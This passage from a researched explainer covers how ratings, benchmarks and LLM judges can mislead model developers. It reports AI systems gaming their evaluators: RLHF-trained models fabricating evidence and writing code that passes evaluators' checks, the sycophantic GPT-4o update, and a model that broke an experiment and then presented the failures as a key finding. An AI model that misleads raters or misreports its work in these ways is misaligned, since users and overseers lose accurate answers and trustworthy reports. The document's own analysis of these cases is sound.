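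The figures are less reliable than they look because a language model identified the markers, and Bakhshi did not formally check its coding against that of human coders. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the models had instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, and the human authors did not. Bakhshi thinks these instructions probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy, so that the study understates the problem. But they could just as well have increased it, because a model told to show uncertainty may use a stock phrase when it has no particular doubt.

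Even a perfect count would cover only the form of a hedge. "According to a large trial" counts as a genuine marker even if the trial doesn't exist, and "clearly" counts as one even before a false claim. An evaluator could still use the distinction to control only for performed hesitancy, or to tell a rewriter which hedges to keep, but would need to sort them carefully. Bakhshi classes "It depends on how one defines causation" as performed because it doesn't specify the definitions. If the next two sentences supplied them, deleting that sentence would make the answer worse.

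## What happens when models are trained or selected to win ratings?

Corrections for style, such as a regression that estimates how much voters reward length, are based on the answers that existing models happen to write. But developers also train models on people's preferences and use ratings to decide which version to release. Both practices favour whatever earns a high rating, including answers that graders overrate, so a rating that used to track quality fairly well can stop doing so. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

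### How optimisation spoils a good measure

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem using a model that has only three possible answers to a request. Each answer's score is based 60% on quality and 40% on superficial appeal.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
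| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score correlates with quality at 0.88 across the answers the model normally gives, so it would pass most checks of a metric. But answer C, the worst answer, has the highest score. A model trained to maximise the score would always give answer C, and average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

A little optimisation would still help. Suppose the developer has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

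| Answers to choose from | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality rises with four answers to choose from because A usually replaces B. With a hundred, answer C appears at least once 87% of the time, and it is always chosen when it does. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see no reason to stop adding answers.

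*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment. When a learned judge picked the best of many candidates, true quality peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the score the judge gave kept rising. Picking candidates by running them raised true quality steadily to 0.83. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually make results worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the finished model on human judgements that played no part in its training, among other checks. This test guards against quirks of the reward model, but not against a bias that the new raters share with the old ones.

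*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises theoretical results in which the harm from optimising a measure depends on whether true quality or the measure's errors are more prone to extreme values. If quality is, the top-scoring models tend to be very good. If the errors are, the top scorers tend to be models that the measure badly overrates, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. A developer can't easily tell which case applies, because extreme errors are rare in the ordinary answers used to check the measure.

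### How selection creates false agreement

Selection can also make independent measures dependent. In the earlier example of shared bias, each of three measures approved 80% of real improvements and 40% of style changes. Of the style changes, 25% were persuasive enough to mislead all three measures, and each measure independently approved 20% of the rest.

Now suppose a company tries many changes and releases only those that lay raters prefer. Among the style changes that lay raters prefer, 62.5% (0.25 / 0.4) are of the persuasive kind, up from 25% before selection. An LLM judge and a panel of experts then assess a released version. If only its style changed, the chance that both approve is 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. If its content improved, the chance is also 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Because the two chances are equal, approval from both doesn't change the probability that the content improved.

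The company has picked out the cases in which the judge and the experts tend to make the same mistake as the lay raters. This makes neither the judge nor the experts more biased than before. An answer key would be much safer here, as long as the company doesn't also select for high scores on it.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has this effect. They chose two tasks with reliable answer keys. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test, 34 on average.

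The researchers trained a small model for each task, using rewards that imitated human raters. For the reading task, one reward model had been trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on votes from Arena's website. For the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest official tests, because people in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

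Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programming answers; they had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Judges were paid more for correct verdicts.

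| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the answers from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

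Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly, in one case with realistic statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less.

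### Bugs in the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that major bugs may have caused much of this result. They had planned to build on the study, but noticed that each reading model they trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

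The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what was left, so the model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models couldn't recognise it either, because they didn't receive the passage at all. That left little to reward except a convincing argument. In the programming task, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

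Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Arena reward. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

They also cut the text again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. They go too far in their summary when they blame the exploitation of the reward entirely on the missing text. The exploitation disappeared even with the text missing, so the newer model or the reasoning step must have helped stop it.

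Nobody judged the corrected model's answers, which leaves another gap. The model was right much more often, but its remaining wrong answers could be more convincing than before, and the false acceptance rate counts only wrong answers.

The two sides agree on more than the post's title suggests. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products. They would also be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues told them that withholding information was deliberate, since people in a hurry can't check a long text either, though their paper doesn't mention this. Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion but accept that where unintended deception begins is debatable.

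Their defence is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for a hurried reader. It is weaker for the model in training, because a developer would normally let that model see the text it was answering questions about. The reading experiments still show that evaluators are easily misled when a model learns from a reward that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, so the figure of 24.1 points shouldn't be used as a general estimate. The programming result is stronger, but it depends on ten evaluators, nine of whom made more mistakes after the model's training (p = 0.049).

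### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a real product involved user feedback. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

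The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though other causes may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update's system message, the standing instructions given to the model, had unintended effects.

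OpenAI had tested the update before release. It generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of requests to test personality and abilities such as maths and coding. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. But some of the in-house experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

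OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against these subjective doubts and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system message that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Neither of the two favourable measures was good evidence about sycophancy. The offline evaluations didn't test for it, and the A/B tests counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Those ratings were likely to rise whether or not the answers had improved. A majority vote among the three measures would have led to the same mistake.

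The testers' doubts were a good reason to investigate further before launching, because the model had not been trained to win their approval. That doesn't mean experts should always overrule the numbers. The testers specialized in how models should behave, but their warning was vague enough to pass for a matter of taste, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

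### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to change its process:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release
- give more weight to spot checks by people who use the model
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy
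- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles of behaviour
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI added the sycophancy tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model in offline evaluations, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

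However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and the company doesn't explain how much the scoring in the tests differed from the scoring in training. If they were much the same, some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to avoid the forms of flattery that the scorer could recognise. That would be a milder form of the problem with the thumbs-up ratings.

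OpenAI has since widened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced evaluations of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, alongside work with more than 170 mental health experts. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card (2026) still reports results for emotional reliance, which were slightly worse than before, though the difference was not statistically significant. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) gives evaluation results for an update to an existing model, a kind of release OpenAI had once thought too minor to announce.

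The promise to block launches is much harder to check. In its discussion of sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI doesn't state what score would have stopped the release, and a blocked launch might leave no public trace.

### Publishing the best of many scores

A company can also raise its ratings without further training, by making several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies do this on its public ranking. In March 2025, shortly before launching its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the site. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

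Because every rating contains some random error, the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. If the versions are equally good, the highest rating will be too high, on average, by the standard error of a rating multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of versions. The factor is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the top-rated of 27 equally good versions will appear, on average, about 20 points better than it is.

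Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model to Arena twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical models overlap, but a company with one submission could still have to publish a score of 1,052 while a competitor with two could choose the better one.

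The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulation uses an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote on the chosen model. Its figure is a more plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Arena runs the ranking and many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes in it.

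Arena adds that any substantial gain must therefore come from a better model. This follows only if "better" means more popular with its voters. If Meta chose the version with the most charming answers out of 27, collecting another 100,000 votes would not remove the advantage that charm gives it with voters.

Companies can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, the benchmark based on Arena users' requests. Gains on other tasks were limited. Arena points out that an LLM judge scores Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard and Arena's ranking. But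 a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of data, as with the score in the three-answer example.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and cap the number of versions a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Arena agreed to make its testing policy more explicit. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena also planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

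### The Llama 4 that voters liked

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena's ranking. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *Llama 4*. That version, which ranked second, was not the one the public could download. In a statement Willison also quotes, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version for public inspection and tightened their rules.

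Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. It had labelled this one as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site didn't specifically forbid customised models. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when the site added the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd, below several older models.

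The regression for style would have given only a weak warning. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place when the site controlled for length and formatting, whereas about thirty places separated the two versions. The experimental version may have given better answers. It may also have appealed to voters in ways that the regression didn't measure, such as its enthusiastic tone. Checking both versions' answers to the same requests claim by claim could help to settle this.

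### Does a warmer manner make models less accurate?

Tuning a model to be likeable might also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

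The warm models made more mistakes than the original models, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that allowed for differences between models and tests. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

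Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The warm models' answers were shorter, but the average rise was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Training three of the models on cold, matter-of-fact rewrites of the same replies did little harm and sometimes helped. The smallest model lost 8.6 points on a standard knowledge test, but scores on that test and a standard mathematics test otherwise barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed most of the problem.

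The study matters for any attempt to separate style from content, because training a model on thousands of replies rewritten only for style may also change the content of its future answers.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth was the cause. They added a comparison missing from the first study by training models on the original replies without rewriting them. They also trained models on a second set of examples that resembled the test questions. With these examples, they compared a warm tone throughout with a tone suited to each subject, such as direct for maths and warm for emotional support. The table averages their results for three small models.

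| Training | Common misconceptions | Trivia | Medicine | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 56% | 64% | 50% |
| Chat replies, original tone | 69% | 49% | 59% | 46% |
| Chat replies, warm | 71% | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Test-like examples, warm | 76% | 55% | 64% | 35% |
| Test-like examples, suited tone | 74% | 56% | 61% | 52% |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests. This is convincing for small models but less so for larger ones, because Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training used the same conversations and did little harm. They didn't try cold training on their smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is one of the three models Shi and colleagues tested. Small models may lose accuracy more easily with any further training.

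The last column, which shows how often models under pressure were honest about what they otherwise treated as true, supports part of the original claim. With test-like examples, warm training hardly affected accuracy but lowered honesty in all three models, by 15 points on average. The version with a suited tone learned from the same requests and did not show this average decline, so the mismatch can't explain the difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that uniform warmth has costs on some tasks.

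Instructions can have similar effects without any training. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts produced its best trivia score. The instruction to be warm in every reply also halved a small Llama model's score on medical reasoning but raised its maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to work through the problems. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) also found large differences among 13 models told to play more or less agreeable characters. Playing a more agreeable character made some models more sycophantic and others less so, and made no difference in the rest.

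## What does each pattern of agreement and disagreement show?

Training a model to be warm, or releasing the version that voters like best, can raise one measure of quality while the others stay flat or fall. The combination of results is therefore a clue to what changed. The table lists five common combinations, with the most likely explanation for each, the strongest alternative, and the easiest further test that could distinguish between them.

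| Result | Leading explanation | Strongest rival | Cheapest further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics, lay ratings and expert ratings all rise | Content improved | The measures share a bias, or the developer picked this version for its scores | Score both versions on new questions with an answer key |
| Only lay ratings rise | Only style changed | Answers improved in a way that the metrics and experts didn't assess, such as following instructions | Rewrite both versions' answers in one style and ask lay raters again |
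| Only metrics rise | The test questions leaked, or the developer tuned the model to the test | The model improved at a narrow skill | Write new questions of the same kind |
| Only experts see a gain | The new version fixes errors that lay raters can't spot and metrics don't cover | The experts share a taste, or the result is chance | Have a second panel check the improvements that the first panel named |
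| Lay ratings rise and experts see a loss | An attractive style hides worse content | Experts and users want different things | Show lay raters the faults that the experts found and let them choose again |

A measure may appear flat only because it was too imprecise to detect a rise. If experts would prefer the new version 55% of the time, a test with 100 expert comparisons will give a statistically significant result only about one time in six. A company that collects thousands of lay ratings and 100 expert ones will therefore often conclude that only the lay ratings rose, even when a larger panel of experts would have agreed with the lay raters. The explanations in the table apply only if the flat results are precise enough to rule out a gain worth having.

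### When the measures rise together

AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, have recently improved on very different kinds of tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the highest score among models that reason before answering has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

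The Remote Labor Index instead uses human evaluators, who compare an agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, with what a paid professional produced. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the index's launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

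A shared taste for style is unlikely to explain both trends. An attractive rendering might sway someone judging an architect's drawing, but style can't affect whether a mathematical answer matches the key. A more serious complication is that the Center for AI Safety ran the newer models with better supporting software, which may account for some of the rise to 15.8%. Running an old model with the new software would show how much. Neither index uses lay ratings, so this case covers only two of the three measures.

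### When only the ratings rise

In early 2023, several groups trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and said the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations, the largest based on Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

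Seventy-one crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were surprised and impressed at first, but tests with answer keys changed their view. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and some measures of how closely its answers resembled ChatGPT's.

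| | LLaMA | LLaMA trained on ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on Natural Questions | 20% | 15% | 31% |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

(The last column compares a second set of ChatGPT's answers with the first, except for accuracy and tone.) The imitation had picked up nearly all of ChatGPT's writing style but had become less accurate. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, it wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

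Style alone may not explain the results, for two reasons. First, the original LLaMA often failed to do what it was asked, while the imitations stayed on task, a real improvement that the crowdworkers were right to value. Second, the researchers scored Natural Questions by exact match, which can penalise a chatty answer even if it contains the right name. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test raised the score to 27%, and part of that gain may have come from learning the expected format.

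The scoring problem can't explain everything, because the imitations trained on conversations didn't improve on any of the benchmarks, including MMLU, which is multiple choice. Better instruction-following can explain why raters preferred an imitation to the original LLaMA. But ChatGPT also followed instructions and knew far more, so style remains the best explanation for why raters so often judged the imitation to be as good as ChatGPT. An LLM judge would not have exposed the problem with the human ratings, because GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', although it preferred ChatGPT's answers slightly more often.

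Gudibande and colleagues also found that adding more ChatGPT conversations to the training data hardly changed the ratings, while starting from a larger model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores. A developer with only the ratings would have seen that both methods could produce a model that raters liked, but not that adding conversations left the model's knowledge almost unchanged.

### When only the metrics rise

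A leaked test can produce the opposite result. In SWE-bench Verified, once the standard benchmark for coding agents, agents try to fix problems in real software, and automated tests check their fixes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reported flawed tests and signs that the problems had leaked into models' training data. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

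Leaked test questions can raise a model's scores even when human raters and experts see no improvement. A broken test that rejects correct code can hide an improvement that they do see.

Even a sound test may cover too little. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. METR reported in March 2026 that they would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests, even after it adjusted for their tendency to reject some human-written solutions. Code that passes the tests can still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore a project's conventions.

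This doesn't show that half of the agents' apparent progress was false. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to revise their code after criticism, as a human contributor would. METR has since tested newer models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Still, a rising pass rate is evidence of working code, and anyone who wants code that a project can use has to measure that separately.

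Changes can also need fixing after a maintainer approves them. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 changes by five AI coding agents that popular open-source projects had accepted, along with 5,044 accepted changes by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If one in ten human changes needed fixing, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of problem, which could explain some of the gap. Of the fixes to the agents' changes, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original change. Later repairs are still a useful check on reviewers, because a persuasive description may sway a maintainer but doesn't affect whether the program crashes.

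### Epoch AI's hand grading

Metrics can also give two models about the same score when experts see a large difference. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade each result against a rubric that lists what they would expect from an employee. The score is the share of items that the model gets right, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

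*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 65%. Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November. The new models nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but in the hand grading Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%. None of the six models Hong tested met the standard for an employee.

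One explanation is that the index leaves out much of what Epoch's staff do. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and Epoch's work often requires judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code presumably ran without trouble, so an automated test might have passed it, but a researcher would see at once that the conclusion was worthless.

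Models with similar average scores can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports similar index scores for GPT-6 Astra (166) and Fable 5.1 (164). Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths. If Epoch's tasks depend more on some skills than on others, two models with the same index score could easily perform differently on them.

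The main alternative explanation is that the 17-point gap partly reflects Epoch's taste. All the tasks come from one organisation, and some rubric items depend on judgments such as whether a chart looks cluttered. Epoch could easily test this by having other researchers regrade the same work without knowing which model produced it, and by measuring how much of the gap comes from factual errors.

Users' reactions give the graders some support. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative. He complains that the model struggles to work out what the user wants, even though it solves extremely hard problems, and says it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value. He is one commentator summarising the reactions he has seen, so this is weaker evidence than a blind comparison. But OpenAI's chief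 executive, Sam Altman, also conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

Rubric scores can also overstate or understate progress. Hong and colleagues point out that a model that scores 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have met only the easier items. They also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. Dropping tasks once models master them lowers the average, so scores could stay flat even as models become able to take over more tasks.

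### When experts see something that others don't

The best example of a gain that only experts noticed comes from professional translators, who recognised the quality of human translations when the crowd and the metrics often didn't. The translators might have agreed because they shared the same taste, but a second group of professionals using a different method produced almost the same ranking. This comparison is close to the test suggested in the table, and its result supports the experts' judgement.

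The same test could give the opposite result. A second panel could confirm that a new version had added the disclaimers one psychiatrist wanted, but still think they made no difference.

The most worrying combination is a rise in lay ratings and a fall in expert ratings. OpenAI had a mild warning of this kind before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Even then, experts may be applying a standard that users have good reason not to share. In the study of empathy, for instance, crowdworkers were better than experts at predicting how a supportive message had made its recipient feel.

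Evaluators can tell these cases apart at little cost by showing lay raters the faults that the experts found. For example, they could tell raters who chose the polished vitamin C answer that its claim about halving the number of colds applies only to people under extreme physical strain. If most of these raters then switch to the plain answer, they wanted accuracy and the style had misled them. If raters keep their choice after learning that an answer omits a disclaimer, they probably care less about disclaimers than the expert does. Raters may also switch just because they think the evaluator wants them to, so some of them should see an equally official-looking comment about a trivial fault.

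### Reading the disagreements one by one

A correlation or an average shows how much two measures differ. To find out why, someone has to read the answers on which they differ.

In *Beyond Text Matching*, Shang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for binary reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its compiled machine code. Security analysts use it to study malicious software. Models suggested names for functions, summarized what the code did, or rewrote it to be more readable. Three experts and nine LLM judges then scored 1,233 of these outputs from 1 to 5.

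The experts' individual scores were at least two points apart on 253 of the 1,233 outputs. The judges' average was at least two points from the experts' final score on 149. Only 23 outputs were in both groups. If the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about 31 (253 × 149 / 1,233), so the judges were no more likely to differ from the experts on outputs where the experts had differed among themselves. Shang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of disagreement are largely distinct.

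This is probably right, but their definitions make a small overlap more likely. The experts mostly disagreed about outputs of medium quality. If their scores are 2, 3 and 4 and they settle on 3, the average of nine judges has to be 1 or 5 to count as a disagreement, which rarely happens. The causes of the disagreements are better evidence than the overlap. Among the experts, the researchers found no clear pattern beyond the subjectivity of judging middling work. Among 100 disagreements between experts and judges, they found three:

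- In 34 cases the code lacked clues to its meaning, such as readable text, so the judges had to guess.
- In 14 the judges needed to see other parts of the program.
- In 12 the judges rewarded an output that read well but had no support in the code.

The experts could look at the original source code, but the judges' instructions included only the decompiled version. Many of the first 48 cases may therefore reflect missing information rather than bad judgement. Giving the judges the source code and rescoring those outputs would test this at very little cost, although analysts studying real malware seldom have the source.

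The cases where the judges praised bad outputs are more troubling. The judges gave scores above 3 to 46.7% of the outputs that experts scored 1 or 2. Among 100 of these outputs that seemed fluent, the figure was 59.0%. The researchers call this bias toward fluent outputs slight, and it came mainly from plausible function names. But the judges were too lenient with bad outputs even without the added effect of fluency.

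*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found a consistent difference between the standards of human raters and those of a model judge. Five models read interviews with maths teachers and explained in one sentence what a speaker was trying to express at each point. Trained human raters scored 60 of these interpretations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them using standard criteria supplied by Amazon. The table shows three of the largest disagreements, with scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

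| The speaker's words | The model's interpretation | People | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes long experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |
| "So we're talking about a PD that" | The interviewee discusses professional development | 2.44 | 5.00 |

The judge marked down the first interpretation because the speaker hadn't said it explicitly. In the other two cases, it gave full marks to sentences that were on topic but, according to the human raters, said little about what the speaker meant.

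Part of the disagreement arises because the human and judge scores measure different things. The human score is an average of accuracy, nuance and coherence. In the first two rows, the judge's score is for "faithfulness", which Amazon defines as staying grounded in the context and adding nothing unsupported. A literal reader of that definition could reasonably reject an inference about astonishment, but full marks for the second speaker's long experience are harder to defend. Rewriting the criterion to allow obvious inferences and scoring the same 60 interpretations again would show how much of the problem lay in the instructions.

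The judge's coherence scores were no use for this purpose, because it gave full marks to 59 of the 60 interpretations. Yet its average scores placed the same two models at the bottom as the human raters did. Han and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to eliminate weak models and people to choose among the rest. The evidence for this is thin, since two random rankings of five models would agree on the bottom two one time in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the bottom two, also often stopped mid-sentence, an unusually easy fault to notice.

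### An invented test of two versions

Suppose a health service is deciding whether to switch to a new version of the model behind its public question-answering chatbot. Before collecting any data, it writes down two hypotheses. The first is that the content has improved, so the new version will make fewer false claims and fewer serious errors. The second is that only the style has changed, so people will prefer the new version but errors will be about as common as before.

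The service also decides how large an improvement must be to matter. It chooses a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of claims supported by evidence, and a fall of 5 points in the share of answers with a serious error. Setting these thresholds now prevents anyone from adjusting them later to suit the results.

Both versions answer the same 800 questions, drawn at random from those that people have really asked. The service then uses three measures.

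*Lay ratings.* For each question, one lay rater compares the two answers without knowing which version wrote which. A tie counts as half a win. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, the service needs

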